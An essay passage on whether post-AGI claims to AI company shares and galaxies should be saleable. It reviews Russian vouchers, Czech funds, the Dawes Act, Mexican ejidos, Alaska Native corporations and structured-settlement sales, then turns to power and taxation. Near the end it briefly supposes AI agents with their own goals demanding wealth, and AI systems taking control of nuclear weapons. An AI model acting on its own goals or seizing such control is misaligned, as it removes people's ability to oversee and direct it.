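Most of these processes can happen without any trade in claims. Suppose every claim is inalienable and pays $10,000 a year. Ana spends all of it, while Ben spends half and invests the rest in robots and buildings at 5 percent. After a century, Ben has about $13 million in addition to his claim. Ana has only her claim, which would be worth about $200,000 at the same rate of return. Astral Codex Ten gives a more extreme example in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year, so someone who saves half of a $50,000 basic income begins the second year with $25 million. People who had collected and invested such payments for a thousand years would be vastly richer than anyone born recently, even if every payment had been equal.

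If Ana could sell her claim, she could end up with nothing, and Ben could own her claim as well as his robots. A ban on sales would therefore do more to protect the poorest people than to limit the wealth of the richest. It would also limit concentration in the yard-sale model, because part of everyone's wealth would stay out of the trading. In a version of that model with economic growth, described by Greenberg and Gao, one person still ends up with nearly everything if new wealth goes to people in proportion to what they already have. The distribution stabilizes if poorer people get more than a proportional share, and an equal dividend that nobody could sign away would be a strong form of this second case.

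The claims themselves, however, can become concentrated only if people may trade them. A collector who wants a thousand galaxies can't get them by saving if no one may sell. If sales are legal, he can buy his neighbours' claims in an afternoon, whereas Ben, by saving more than Ana, would need over a century to become ten times as rich as she is.

An inalienable claim protects more wealth the more of the economy it covers. Trammell puts natural resources at around 5 percent of world income today, but expects the share to approach 100 percent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Suppose everyone has an equal, inalienable claim to all natural resources, on Earth and in space, while a few patient savers own everything else. Someone who has only her claim would receive a twentieth of the average income at today's share, and almost the whole average if the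 share neared 100 percent, because the savers' machines would earn very little once resources were the scarce input. Equal, inalienable shares in today's AI companies would probably cover less of the economy every year, because new companies would keep taking business from the old ones.

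## What happened when equal shares were handed out

Governments have several times given people equal or fairly equal shares of something valuable and let them sell, either at once or after a delay. Ownership or control often ended up with far fewer people, as Nozick would have expected. But this did not always happen because recipients sold their shares. Insiders, fund managers, tax collectors and governments also played a large part, and a ban on sales would have stopped only some of them.

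### A voucher for every Russian

From October 1992, every Russian, children included, could collect a privatisation voucher from a savings bank for 25 rubles, or about five cents. The voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles. Its holder could exchange it for shares in a state company at an auction, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or sell it to anyone for cash. Lieberman and Nellis (1995) report in *Russia*, a World Bank volume on the programme, that about 146 million people had collected their vouchers by the end of January 1993.

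The reformers let people sell partly because poor people could use the cash, and many would have sold on the black market anyway. They also intended some of the concentration of ownership that followed, because someone with a big stake in a badly run factory has a reason to replace its managers.

Vouchers sold for little. The price stayed below $10 until the middle of 1993 and passed $20 that November (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993, *Privatizing Russia*). Some people got less than the market price. Clarke (1992), in *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia*, describes a notice outside a Moscow bread shop that offered 1,000 rubles for a voucher when exchanges in the city were paying a little over 4,000. All the tags with the buyer's phone number were gone, but we can't tell from one notice how many people accepted such offers.

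The price also moved with political news. It nearly reached 50,000 rubles in March 1994, partly because of inflation, and had dropped to 20,000 by the start of June, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. A week later Moscow's mayor changed his mind about the programme, and the price rose by almost 16,000 rubles in a day. Someone who sold just before the rise could have received little more than half the next day's price, even if she knew a lot about Russian factories.

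Most Russians did not sell their vouchers. In a poll reported in The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*, 46 percent had invested them in companies or funds, 30 percent had sold them, and 24 percent had given them away or done nothing. If the poll was accurate, people sold about 44 million vouchers. The newspaper compared the going price to the cost of a meal at Pizza Hut, but a family struggling with inflation could sensibly have sold even at that price.

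Some buyers put together large holdings. The entrepreneur Kakha Bendukidze, for example, used vouchers to buy a big stake in Uralmash, an engineering company with 34,000 employees. Boycko and colleagues calculate that, at the auction price, all of Uralmash was worth about $4 million.

### The shares that vouchers could not buy

The vouchers were equal, but they bought only a small part of Russian industry. Before a company went to auction, its workers and managers chose how many shares to reserve for themselves. In 78 percent of the companies that had registered by July 1993, they chose to buy 51 percent of the voting shares at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992. Prices in Russia rose more than tenfold in 1992, so the shares were nearly free. The average company sold about 21 percent of its shares for vouchers, below the required minimum of 29 percent.

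A nurse or a pensioner got one voucher, while a worker at an aluminium plant got a voucher and a cheap stake in the plant. In a nineteen-company survey that Lieberman and Nellis include, employees and managers held about 70 percent of the shares after the auctions, local government property funds held 16 percent, and outsiders held 14 percent.

If the government had banned the sale of vouchers and everyone had exchanged theirs for shares, insiders would still have owned most of the typical company, because they got their majority before the auction began. The ban would have had some effect later, since managers used vouchers and cash to add to their holdings. They started with between 3 and 10 percent of a company and reached about 17 percent on average in the survey, by bidding at auctions and buying shares from their own workers. Some investment funds also bought shares to resell to managers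 at a profit.

The auction prices were puzzlingly low. Boycko and colleagues estimate that they valued all of Russian industry at about $5 billion, or perhaps $10 billion on other assumptions. The truck and limousine maker ZIL, which had more than 100,000 workers and extensive Moscow real estate, was valued at $16 million. Russian manufacturers were worth about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 for American manufacturers on the stock market.

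Many of the factories were in bad shape, but Boycko and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the weak position of outside shareholders. Managers could sell a company's assets to firms they owned themselves, change the list of shareholders or rig the annual meeting. Workers could demand the profits as wages. A share in such a company might never pay a dividend, even if the company's machines were valuable. So a Russian who sold her voucher for $10 may have valued it accurately, having correctly judged that the people running the factory would keep the money.

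Investment funds were supposed to help small investors by pooling their vouchers. Lieberman and Nellis count 45 million vouchers in 624 funds by May 1994. *Voucher Privatization Funds* reports that the funds held 23.2 percent of all the vouchers collected but only 5.7 percent of company ownership. The second figure is much lower because less than a quarter of the typical company was on sale for vouchers. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 funds with holdings in about 5,000 companies and concluded that the funds had little influence over how insiders ran the companies.

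Other funds were frauds. As the voucher programme was ending, television news regularly showed people who had given their vouchers to an unlicensed fund whose directors then disappeared, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*. Nozick would not defend those transfers, since his principle of transfer excludes fraud.

Gazprom, the gas monopoly, is an extreme example of insiders turning privatization to their advantage. Treisman (2010) reports in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* that the state gave away 58.9 percent of the company for vouchers. Gazprom itself received 10 percent of its own shares and later sold them very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its top executives. Another 15 percent went to its workers. The public could bid for the remaining 33.9 percent at regional auctions that Gazprom ran.

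### The loans of 1995

Critics of tradable post-AGI claims use Russia as a warning, but their account is only partly true because they blame voucher sales for the results of a separate, later scheme known as loans for shares. They say that ordinary people got shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and that within a decade a few men controlled the economy.

In late 1995 the Russian government was short of money and facing an election that the Communists seemed likely to win. It borrowed about $800 million from a handful of businessmen and companies, and let them hold stakes in twelve large state enterprises as security. It did not repay the loans by September 1996, which allowed the lenders to auction the stakes, and they usually sold to themselves. Many of the original auctions for the right to lend were also rigged. When the oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in Siberia,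 the local airport closed for the day, and the company's own pension fund won.

No ordinary citizen sold anything in these deals, because the shares belonged to the state. Even if citizens had been barred from selling or giving away their vouchers, the same people could have acquired the same twelve stakes.

Treisman also thinks that the scheme was smaller than its reputation suggests. The stakes made up 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market's value in 1995, and only eight of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008 had any connection with it. Treisman estimates that the managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, who were buying into companies they already ran, got shares for $542 million less than their market value, while the three best-known outside businessmen got a combined discount of $185 million. Treisman judges the buyers less harshly than most writers on the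 subject do, and stock prices are an unreliable measure of value in a market where few foreigners would invest. Even so, it's hard to trace most of Russia's great fortunes to people selling their vouchers for the price of a meal.

People who sold their vouchers did give up a possible gain, though. Based on Treisman's figures, $20 invested in a basket of leading Russian shares in November 1995 would have grown to about $690 by May 2008. Few voucher holders owned that basket, and anyone who did would have had to hold it through the 1998 crash. But a buyer who could afford to lose $20 could wait for the chance of such a gain, while a seller who needed the money for food could not.

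### Czech funds and the owners who delegated

Czechoslovakia also sold vouchers, but its citizens had to pay a real price for them and could not resell their points for cash. Every adult could buy a book of 1,000 investment points for 1,000 crowns, about $34 or a quarter of the average monthly wage. Holders could bid for company shares themselves or assign their points to an investment fund. In the first wave, the government set aside shares with a book value of about 300 billion crowns ($11 billion) for voucher holders.

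Fewer than a million people had registered by the end of 1991, the original deadline. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* dates the surge in registrations to the middle of January 1992, when the Harvard Fund, a private company with no connection to the university, guaranteed to buy back its customers' shares at a fixed minimum price. Other funds copied the offer, and some promised ten times the cost of the voucher book after a year. In the end about 8 million Czechs took part, out of a population of little more than 10 million.

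By the end of the first wave there were 264 funds, and according to *Investment Privatization* they had collected 72 percent of all the points. *Governance Czech-Up* (1996), an article in the trade magazine IR Impact, reported that some fifteen funds owned two-thirds of all the shares on the Prague exchange.

Each Czech participant started with the same number of points, but a large part of the control over Czech industry passed to fund managers in a few Prague offices, even though many people never sold their shares. In a survey of about 1,400 Czechs, 57 percent of those who took part in the first wave had put all their points into funds, and 53 percent of participants had not sold a single share. People who used funds owned shares in them, but the managers chose which companies to buy and cast the votes. Control passed to the managers mainly because people did not want to study the accounts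 of hundreds of factories.

Delegating did harm mainly because the way the funds paid their managers gave them little reason to work for investors. Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of a glassworks and pays its management company 2 percent of the portfolio's value each year. If the managers work hard and make the glassworks worth $1 million more, the fund gains $200,000 and they collect an extra $4,000 a year. If they instead get the glassworks to sell its output to a firm of their own for $1 million less than it is worth, they keep the whole million. Czechs called this "tunnelling". The managers could also earn directors' fees by sitting on the boards of dozens of companies at once.

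To limit the funds' power, the law barred each of them from owning more than 20 percent of a company. Three funds acting together could still outvote everyone else, and a few banks owned most of the big management companies. Pistor and Spicer, in *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization and Beyond*, found that most of the funds in Russia and the Czech Republic did not become viable financial firms, although the planners had expected them to.

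A ban on selling claims would not solve this problem. A government could forbid Ana to sell her share in an AI company but still allow her to let someone else vote it. If it also forbade that, most votes might go unused, and the company's executives would do as they liked.

### Reservation land after 1887

American Indian tribes mostly held their reservations in common until Congress passed the General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act. The government divided the land into plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres, and assigned them to individuals. It held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not freely sell it. Congress wanted to break up the tribes and turn their members into farmers, though few of those members had asked for allotment.

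Land was left over after the plots were handed out. In a tribe of 2,000 people with a million acres, even 160 acres for every person would have taken only 320,000 acres, leaving 680,000. The government called the leftover land "surplus" and could offer it to settlers.

Tribes and their members held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from FEMA, the American disaster agency. A reference article from EBSCO gives 52 million for 1934, and the National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres. By any of these figures, Native Americans lost over 60 percent of their land in 47 years.

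EBSCO attributes 60 million acres of the loss to surplus land that the government disposed of. That leaves 26 to 30 million acres, at most a third of the total, for everything else, including losses of individual plots. Because the government disposed of most of the lost land before any individual owner had a plot to sell, people who cite the Dawes Act as proof that the poor will sell their shares are wrong about most of the loss.

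Not all of the last third was sold voluntarily either. In 1906 the Burke Act allowed the Secretary of the Interior to end the trust period early for anyone he judged "competent". Project 1492 calls it the Forced Fee Patenting Act, because the government could give people full title whether or not they wanted it. *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*, on nativeland.info, explains that full title made a plot subject to both tax and sale. An owner with 80 acres of poor land and no cash might then have to sell it to pay the tax, or lose it to the county. White buyers also used intimidation and fraud.

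We can't tell from acreage figures how many people sold willingly and how many sold out of fear. Some surely did want to sell, since many were not farmers and some plots were too small to support a family. But the government had just dismantled their communities' way of life, so even their willing sales are poor evidence of what people do with an equal share in ordinary conditions.

The trust period is a more instructive precedent because it resembles the waiting period that the AI 2040 supplement suggests for claims on space. It failed partly because officials could end it early by finding an owner competent, which gave anyone who wanted the land a reason to press for more such findings. A waiting period for post-AGI claims would attract the same kind of pressure from much richer buyers. The tax also put owners at risk of losing their land. Similarly, if a government taxed a claim to a galaxy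 that would yield nothing for 2.5 million years, holders without other money would have to sell even if they wanted to keep it.

Congress ended the policy in 1934 and extended the trust on the remaining plots indefinitely. This stopped most of the losses but created a new problem, because each owner's heirs inherited the plot jointly. After several generations, some plots have hundreds of co-owners, and getting them to agree on a lease can cost more than the lease would bring in.

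### Mexico's villages and the right to sell

Mexico tried private ownership of village land twice. In the nineteenth century, liberal governments passed laws to break up the land that indigenous communities held in common. Assies writes in an overview of Mexican land tenure that dispossession followed, a few owners ended up with much of the land, and this created the conditions for the revolution of 1910. After the revolution, the state gave land to groups of villagers called ejidos. A member could farm her plot and leave it to an heir, but could not legally sell, rent or mortgage it.

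A constitutional reform in 1992 let ejidos open their land to sale in stages. An ejido first had to vote to join a government programme, PROCEDE, which measured the plots and issued certificates for them. Members could then sell to one another. To sell freely to outsiders, a member needed full title, which was available only after the ejido's assembly held another vote.

The repeat of the nineteenth century that opponents feared did not happen. By the mid-2000s, members had taken full title to only a few percent of ejido land. *Land Concentration in Mexico after PROCEDE* (2006) reports that private owners held 39 percent of the country, and its figures imply that ejidos and indigenous communities held about half. Later agrarian censuses found that both kinds of common ownership had lasted.

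One reason is that seven in every ten hectares were for common use, such as pasture and forest, and members could never sell them individually. More than half of the ejido members had plots of under five hectares. A plot that size might feed a family or house a son, but a commercial farmer would not pay much for it. Buyers were far more interested in land near cities and beaches. The required votes probably slowed sales too, since a member who wanted to sell had to persuade neighbours who might not want a stranger next door.

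Some sales don't appear in official titles. People sold and rented ejido plots illegally before 1992, and some continued afterward. In Yucatán, influential members worked with businessmen and lawyers to reclassify common forest, which could not lawfully be sold, as saleable farm plots or building land. According to one researcher, tens of thousands of hectares changed hands this way. The people who controlled the paperwork gained much more than ordinary members.

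With those exceptions, Mexico is the best evidence here against the idea that people will rush to sell as soon as the law lets them. It is weaker evidence about claims to space, because Mexican farmers live on their plots, know them well and may have buried their parents nearby. Nobody would have such ties to a galaxy they were allotted.

### Alaska's shares that nobody may sell

In December 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples with the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, which transferred about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations instead of creating reservations. Alaska had twelve regional corporations and about two hundred village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for people living outside Alaska, received money but no land. About 80,000 people qualified for shares. Each normally received 100 shares in a regional corporation,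 and many also received shares in a village corporation.

The act forbade shareholders to sell their shares for twenty years. From December 1991 they would have been free to sell to anyone. Many Native Alaskans feared that outsiders would buy shares from people who needed cash and get the land too. Congress amended the law, and President Reagan signed the change in February 1988. The ban now continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. People can leave their shares to their heirs or give them to close relatives, but they cannot sell them or pledge them for a loan.

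No regional corporation has lifted its ban on selling shares. This suggests that shareholders value the restriction, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because lifting the ban takes a majority of all the votes in the corporation, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep it. Nobody knows how many shareholders would have sold in 1992 if they could have. Still, no outside investor has bought control of any of these corporations in the half century since the settlement, and it is hard to believe that this would be true if the shares had traded freely.

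Equal shares did not produce equal incomes. Cook Inlet Region, the corporation for the area around Anchorage, made a great deal of money from telecommunications and in 2000 paid a special dividend of $500 a share, or $50,000 to someone with 100 shares. Shareholders in less fortunate regions have gone years with little or nothing. The law partly addresses this by requiring each regional corporation to share 70 percent of its income from timber and minerals with the others, in proportion to their numbers of shareholders, so that people in a region without oil get some of the income from a region that has it. The rule does not cover profits from other businesses, such as Cook Inlet's telecommunications profits. A similar rule could help if post-AGI claims covered particular regions of space and some turned out to be nearly empty.

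The other difficulty was that the original act gave shares only to people alive on the day it became law. A girl born in 1972 was in the same position as Ana's daughter Mia, even though nobody had sold anything. She had to wait until a relative died or gave her shares. Later amendments let corporations issue new shares to younger people if existing shareholders voted to dilute their own holdings. Several corporations have done so, but others have not. The ban on sales preserved the 1971 division quite well, but by itself it could not provide shares for people born afterward.

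### What people accept for a steady income

It is hard to tell from the cases so far whether sellers got a fair price, since nobody knew what a Russian factory was really worth. American injury settlements are easier to judge. Someone who wins compensation for a serious injury often receives it as monthly payments over several decades, partly so that she can't spend it all at once. The amounts are fixed and an insurance company pays them, so their present value can be calculated. Since the 1990s, finance companies have made a business of buying these payments for cash.

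The buyers often apply discount rates of 9 to 18 percent a year. At 12 percent, a buyer would pay about $91,000 for payments of $1,000 a month over twenty years. At 4 percent, which is closer to what a safe investment might earn, the same payments are worth $165,000, so the seller gives up 45 percent of their value.

Some people have sold future payments for far less than they were worth. In 2015 The Washington Post reported on a young Baltimore woman, whom it called Rose, who had suffered lead poisoning as a child. She sold 420 monthly payments, due between 2017 and 2052, to a company named Access Funding. The payments totaled nearly $574,000 and had a present value of about $338,000. She received less than $63,000 for them.

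If the payments were all the same size, Rose would have had to discount the future at between 17 and 20 percent a year to find that price fair. It seems likely that she did not know what the payments were worth, though she may have been that impatient or had urgent debts. Her case shows how bad a sale can be, but reporters choose striking cases, so it may not be typical.

The law gave her some protection. Since 2002, a federal tax has taken 40 percent of the buyer's discount unless a court approves the deal beforehand, and nearly every state requires a judge to find that the sale is in the seller's best interest. A judge approved Rose's sale. Maryland also required sellers to get independent advice. In 2016 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Access Funding, alleging that the lawyer who was supposed to advise the sellers took his fees from the company and gave the sellers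 almost no advice. Rose's case is a reason to ask who pays the adviser, whether or not mistakes like hers would justify banning such sales outright.

### Which of these troubles would return after AGI

Russia fits Nozick's prediction fairly well, since equal holdings of vouchers lasted less than two years there. Mexico fits it less well, because most people who became able to sell did not. Neither case tests his judgement that the outcome of free exchange is just, because none of these divisions began with people who were equally wealthy, and hardly any were free of force or fraud. Russia comes closest to a test, but insiders there got their majority separately from the equal division of vouchers.

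So how much the equal claims cover matters at least as much as whether people can sell them. If everyone received an equal share in a fifth of the world's AI companies, and the founders and their staff kept the rest, later trade in that fifth would matter little. A plan for space could start out more equal, since no insiders occupy the galaxies yet. But the people who build the probes and write the software for the register of titles could use their position to enrich themselves, as Gazprom's executives did by running their own auctions.

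Post-AGI claims would probably be worth much more than a voucher. At the top of the price range in the rough guess above, one person's share of the reachable galaxies would be worth $62,500, and a claim on AI companies could be all its owner had to live on. People generally take more care over sums like that than over the price of a pizza, but Rose lost most of the value of payments worth five times that $62,500. A larger claim also gives a buyer more reason to spend weeks persuading one person to sell.

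Other income would help more. Many of the sellers in these cases needed money soon, whether for food in Moscow or for the county tax on a reservation plot. Someone who receives a generous dividend can turn down a bad offer and wait, so long as the dividend starts before she is free to sell and she owes no tax on a claim that yields nothing. Other income would have changed little in Prague, because the Czechs who gave their points to the Harvard Fund were not desperate. They had been promised a tenfold profit and did not want to spend their time reading company accounts.

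Good AI advisers would have told the people in the bread queue that the exchange was paying four times as much, and told Rose what her payments were worth, but they could not have made a small stake in a plundered factory valuable. They might also bring back the Czech problem. If billions of people let AI advisers vote their shares and pick their investments, and three or four companies run nearly all the advisers, those companies could end up with as much control as the fifteen funds in Prague, even though every claim would still be in its first owner's name.

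## Whether concentration matters if everyone stays rich

Many of the people who sold vouchers in Moscow or plots on the reservations needed the money, which is much of why those sales seem wrong. Someone who sells her share of the universe after AGI might need nothing. If she still has good health, a large income and centuries to live, it is less obvious why anyone should mind that the buyer owns a thousand galaxies.

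In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died. His main condition is that politics stays stable enough for him to enjoy the money in peace.

Making everyone rich might cost the owners very little. According to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that warns of frozen inequality, if American billionaires' wealth doubled sixteen times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000. Today 1 percent is less than $8 a person, but sixteen doublings would multiply it by about 65,000. If wealth doubled every six months, this would take eight years.

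### Having enough

In a 1987 essay, "Equality as a Moral Ideal", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people who object to economic inequality are usually troubled that the poor have too little, not that others have more. He reasoned that if the gap itself were the problem, people would also be troubled by the gap between the well-off and the very rich, and most aren't. He also argued that equality can do harm. If ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only forty units, all ten will die if the food is divided equally, but eight could survive if it isn't. In *On Inequality* (2015), Frankfurt concluded that if everyone had enough money, it would be "of no special or deliberate concern" that some had more.

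Frankfurt used "enough" to mean much more than enough to survive. A person has enough if she is content, or could reasonably be content, with what she has, and getting more money isn't important to her. She might still take more if someone offered it.

This view is stronger in a world of abundance than it is today. At present, the money a billionaire spends on a yacht could instead buy medicine for someone who needs it. If the poorest person alive had $10 million a year and no fear of ageing, taking a galaxy from Ben would not lift anyone out of need. Someone who still valued equality for its own sake would have to say that the world would be better in at least one way if Ben's extra galaxies vanished, even though nobody would gain.

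People might still suffer from having less than their neighbours. Mowshowitz cites a recent metastudy in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor wellbeing or mental health. This is mildly reassuring, but researchers cannot yet study a society so unequal that some people own galaxies. Astral Codex Ten suggests that after AGI the remaining inequality might mostly concern prestige goods, such as old artifacts and land on Earth, and that this kind would not be very harmful.

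An income that looks enormous by 2026 standards may not be enough. Critics of the AI 2040 epilogue point out that poor people in rich countries rarely die of famine or plague any more, but some still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. Each time a society removes one cause of death, another takes its place. If Ana needs energy to stay alive and richer people bid up its price, $10 million a year could leave her short. Whether she has enough depends on what her income can buy then, which we can't learn by comparing it with today's incomes.

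### A thousand times as long to live

One critic of the epilogue argues that galaxies differ from mansions because owning more of them lets a person live longer. Someone with one galaxy would run out of usable energy, and die, about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand, and this difference would result from how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

If this is right, the result might be objectionable even on Frankfurt's view. It isn't obvious that someone has enough if she is dying because her energy has run out while her neighbour has enough for another 999 lives as long as hers.

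But Ben's purchases only move years of life to him from the sellers, and perhaps from their children. Someone who never sells her claim lives as long as she would have if everyone had kept theirs, no matter how many galaxies Ben buys.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over its lifetime, a star like the sun gives off enough energy to run one brain for about 2 × 10³⁵ years, and a galaxy of 100 billion such stars could run it for about 2 × 10⁴⁶ years. The owner would have to find a way to store the energy, since the star shines for only about ten billion years. An enhanced mind might also use far more than 20 watts.

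If every year of life is worth as much as the last, a thousand galaxies can sustain a life a thousand times as valuable as one galaxy can. If instead each tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of value, the extra galaxies matter much less. The first galaxy extends a life from 80 years to 2 × 10⁴⁶, which is about 44 tenfold increases, and the other 999 add only three more, or about 7 percent. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and argued that any human life would eventually become tedious if it never ended. But a mind that could keep enlarging itself might not get bored, and intuitions about lives of this length are hard to trust. Someone on the last day of even the longest life might want another year as badly as anyone does now.

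Whether Ana may complain also depends on how she came to sell. If she understood the trade, she gave up years at the far end of an almost endless life for something she wanted sooner. She could also have kept one star, and with it 2 × 10³⁵ years, and sold the rest. Her daughter Mia, who was born after the sale, has a better complaint. A guaranteed minimum would meet most of it, and reserving one star for each of ten billion people would take only a tenth of the Milky Way's stars, or about one in every 200 billion that people might reach. So unless extra years never lose value, the lifespan argument supports a generous minimum more than it supports equal holdings.

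Some people object to waste more than to unequal lives. If twenty people owned 99 percent of the universe and left it empty, or filled it with monuments to themselves, a vast number of good lives would never be lived. On some moral views this would be a terrible loss even if everyone alive had enough. But ten billion equal owners could leave their galaxies empty too. Spreading ownership only makes it less likely that the whole future depends on the tastes of a few people.

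### Power over people who are content

Even if all sellers are content with their incomes and have no use for a galaxy, they may have reason to fear what the buyers can do to them.

Trammell and Ho suggest that in an economy run on capital, concentrated ownership might be an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it. When Ana sells Ben her share in a robot factory, the price reflects what the share is worth to them, but not the danger to Carla if Ben's factories one day build enough drones to overrun the police. Cohen worried about the power that a fortune gives its owner over third parties, and self-replicating machines would make that power much greater. Trammell and Ho compare spreading capital to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects the owners' neighbours too. By selling her share, Ana gives up some of Carla's protection along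 with her own, and nobody pays Carla for the loss.

A ruler with drones does not have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire, and if the drones can build more drones, a head start may be decisive. If a factory can copy itself every month, one factory becomes about a million in twenty months. Someone who starts with a thousand factories reaches a million ten months earlier, and could use those months to stop everybody else. Slower growth could have a similar effect. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing at 150 percent a year and a Chinese one at 100 percent. After ten years America would have gained a ninefold advantage and could easily crush China.

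Resources near Earth carry the same danger. According to *How to make the future better*, a country or company that grabbed unowned resources within the solar system might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. It could then outgrow and dominate everyone else without attacking anyone.

Distant galaxies are much less threatening. Nothing that Ben builds in Andromeda could reach Earth for at least five million years, and some galaxies are too far away ever to send anything back. Ben also has to pay for his galaxies with things he owns here. If today's billionaires spent their whole fortunes on claims, they would hand the sellers the wealth they now use to buy newspapers and influence politicians, so in the short run selling space could spread power on Earth more widely. The effect would be much smaller if claims were cheap, because the billionaires could buy them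 all and keep most of their money. Ben might also borrow against his galaxies and spend the loan here. Still, the argument from power applies far more strongly to AI companies, computing power and the solar system than to other galaxies.

An owner who can buy political influence may not need drones. Mowshowitz accepts that enough wealth soon becomes power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who thinks people reasonably fear that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons and buy up the news media. Graham could once reply that technology billionaires didn't do these things. He now says that all three have happened, though most such billionaires still just want to work on their products.

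Suppose a new law would transfer $10 billion a year from the public to Ben. He could spend $1 billion on getting it passed and still gain $9 billion in the first year. The law would cost each of ten billion other people $1, so hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it. Ben could then use his gains to pay for the next law. If 100,000 people shared his holdings, each would gain only $100,000 a year and would prefer to let the others pay for the lobbying.

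This is a problem even for people who care only that everyone has enough. A law requires the dividend that keeps Ana rich, and if owners can repeal that law, they decide how long she stays rich. Frankfurt could accept this, because he denied only that equality is valuable for its own sake. According to a review of *On Inequality*, he did not oppose policies meant to reduce inequality, and he insisted that his arguments had no political implications.

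### Whether voters could take it back

Goldstein and Salib think democracies could handle very concentrated ownership because leaders need a majority to stay in office. If one company owned all the AI, taking its profits would please nearly everyone and anger only a few. Astral Codex Ten also considers it pretty likely that voters would tax "immortal unemployed plutocrats" once economic growth no longer depended on rewarding capitalists. The tax could reduce the owners' share of total wealth gradually. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year and their fortunes grew by 25 percent after tax, that share would halve about every 18 years.

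Other writers worry that a government funded by taxes on AI would lose interest in its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory behind this comparison is about income that comes from abroad and that only a few citizens help to collect. A typical Gulf state owns its oil and needs little help to sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike.

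Under this reply, ordinary people are protected only if they are among the owners. If five people own the machines, those five can threaten to shut them down, and everyone else has only a vote. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, because people who receive money can buy shares with it. But then their argument gives voters a reason to redistribute before ownership becomes very concentrated.

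It is also unclear what would make the five obey an election. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich share power because the poor might revolt. The poor don't trust a promise to tax the rich more, since the rich could break it once the danger had passed. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise believable because the vote is harder to take back. If robot police made revolt hopeless, the rich would lose this reason to offer the vote, and the rich in an existing democracy would have less reason to respect it.

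Goldstein and Salib answer that technology might instead put very powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach, so rulers would have more to fear than they do now. AI agents with goals of their own might also demand a share of the wealth. But a peace that depends on millions of people being able to destroy cities is unlikely to last, and AI agents that bargained with the rulers might bargain only for themselves.

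Trammell and Ho describe a more peaceful way for taxes to survive. When a rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the other rich citizens in effect punish him, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue him. They keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. This arrangement doesn't depend on anyone's labour and could in principle last indefinitely. But it is probably much safer with a million rich taxpayers than with five, because five could more easily agree to stop paying.

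*How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. One of its suggestions is to give citizens superintelligent advisers on how to keep power widely distributed. That might help voters notice a threat early, but whom the machines obey matters more, because advice can't stop armed drones. Astral Codex Ten suggests checking whether companies instruct their AI to side with the company or the government when the two conflict. In *Introducing Plan A*, AI systems that researchers are very certain they have aligned take control of the nuclear weapons and refuse to help with a coup, while elected leaders go on deciding policy. If that worked, Ben could not turn his fortune into an army, though he could still buy newspapers and pay for campaigns.

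He might even be able to create voters. Goldstein and Salib point out that if each AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most supporters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs built to do a particular person's bidding, or capping AIs' share of the total vote.

All of this becomes harder once people leave Earth. Forethought notes that governments now pay for public goods by forcing people to contribute, which would be difficult if taxpayers lived in different galaxies. Astral Codex Ten imagines rich owners who rule colony worlds as immortal god-kings and compete for settlers by offering good living conditions. Settlers could choose carefully before leaving, but once they arrived, the next colony might be decades away and the king might own all the ships. Voters who want to limit the largest holdings would probably have to do so before the owners leave.

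### The rush before AGI

The expectation of unequal holdings could do harm before anyone owns a galaxy. If people believe that whatever they hold when AGI arrives will buy their share of the future, they have a reason to acquire as much as they can first. Some might make reckless bets or fight safety rules that would delay their gains. The AI 2040 supplement similarly warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they may spend the transition competing for it when they should be cooperating to reduce the risks.

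Suppose the founder of an AI company expects her stake to buy 4,000 galaxies. A year of safety testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe that leaves her with nothing from 10 percent to 9 percent, but a rival would take half her business. She can expect 3,600 galaxies on average without the tests and 1,820 with them, so if she wants as many as possible, she skips the tests. Now suppose nobody can buy galaxies, and she will get two whatever her company is worth. She can expect 1.80 without the tests and 1.82 with them, so she runs them. A founder who only wanted a comfortable life would probably run them in either case.

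If people foresaw billions of holders selling galaxies cheaply, they would be more tempted to get rich beforehand. At a rough guess of $250 to $25,000 per galaxy, $1 million invested today would buy between 40 and 4,000.

Many people want money before AGI because they are afraid of being poor, not because they want galaxies, and a dividend they trusted would probably calm them more than any rule about space. A commenter on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that personal savings might matter little for comfort but a lot to someone who can always use more resources to satisfy their preferences. There may be few such people, but some could be running AI companies.

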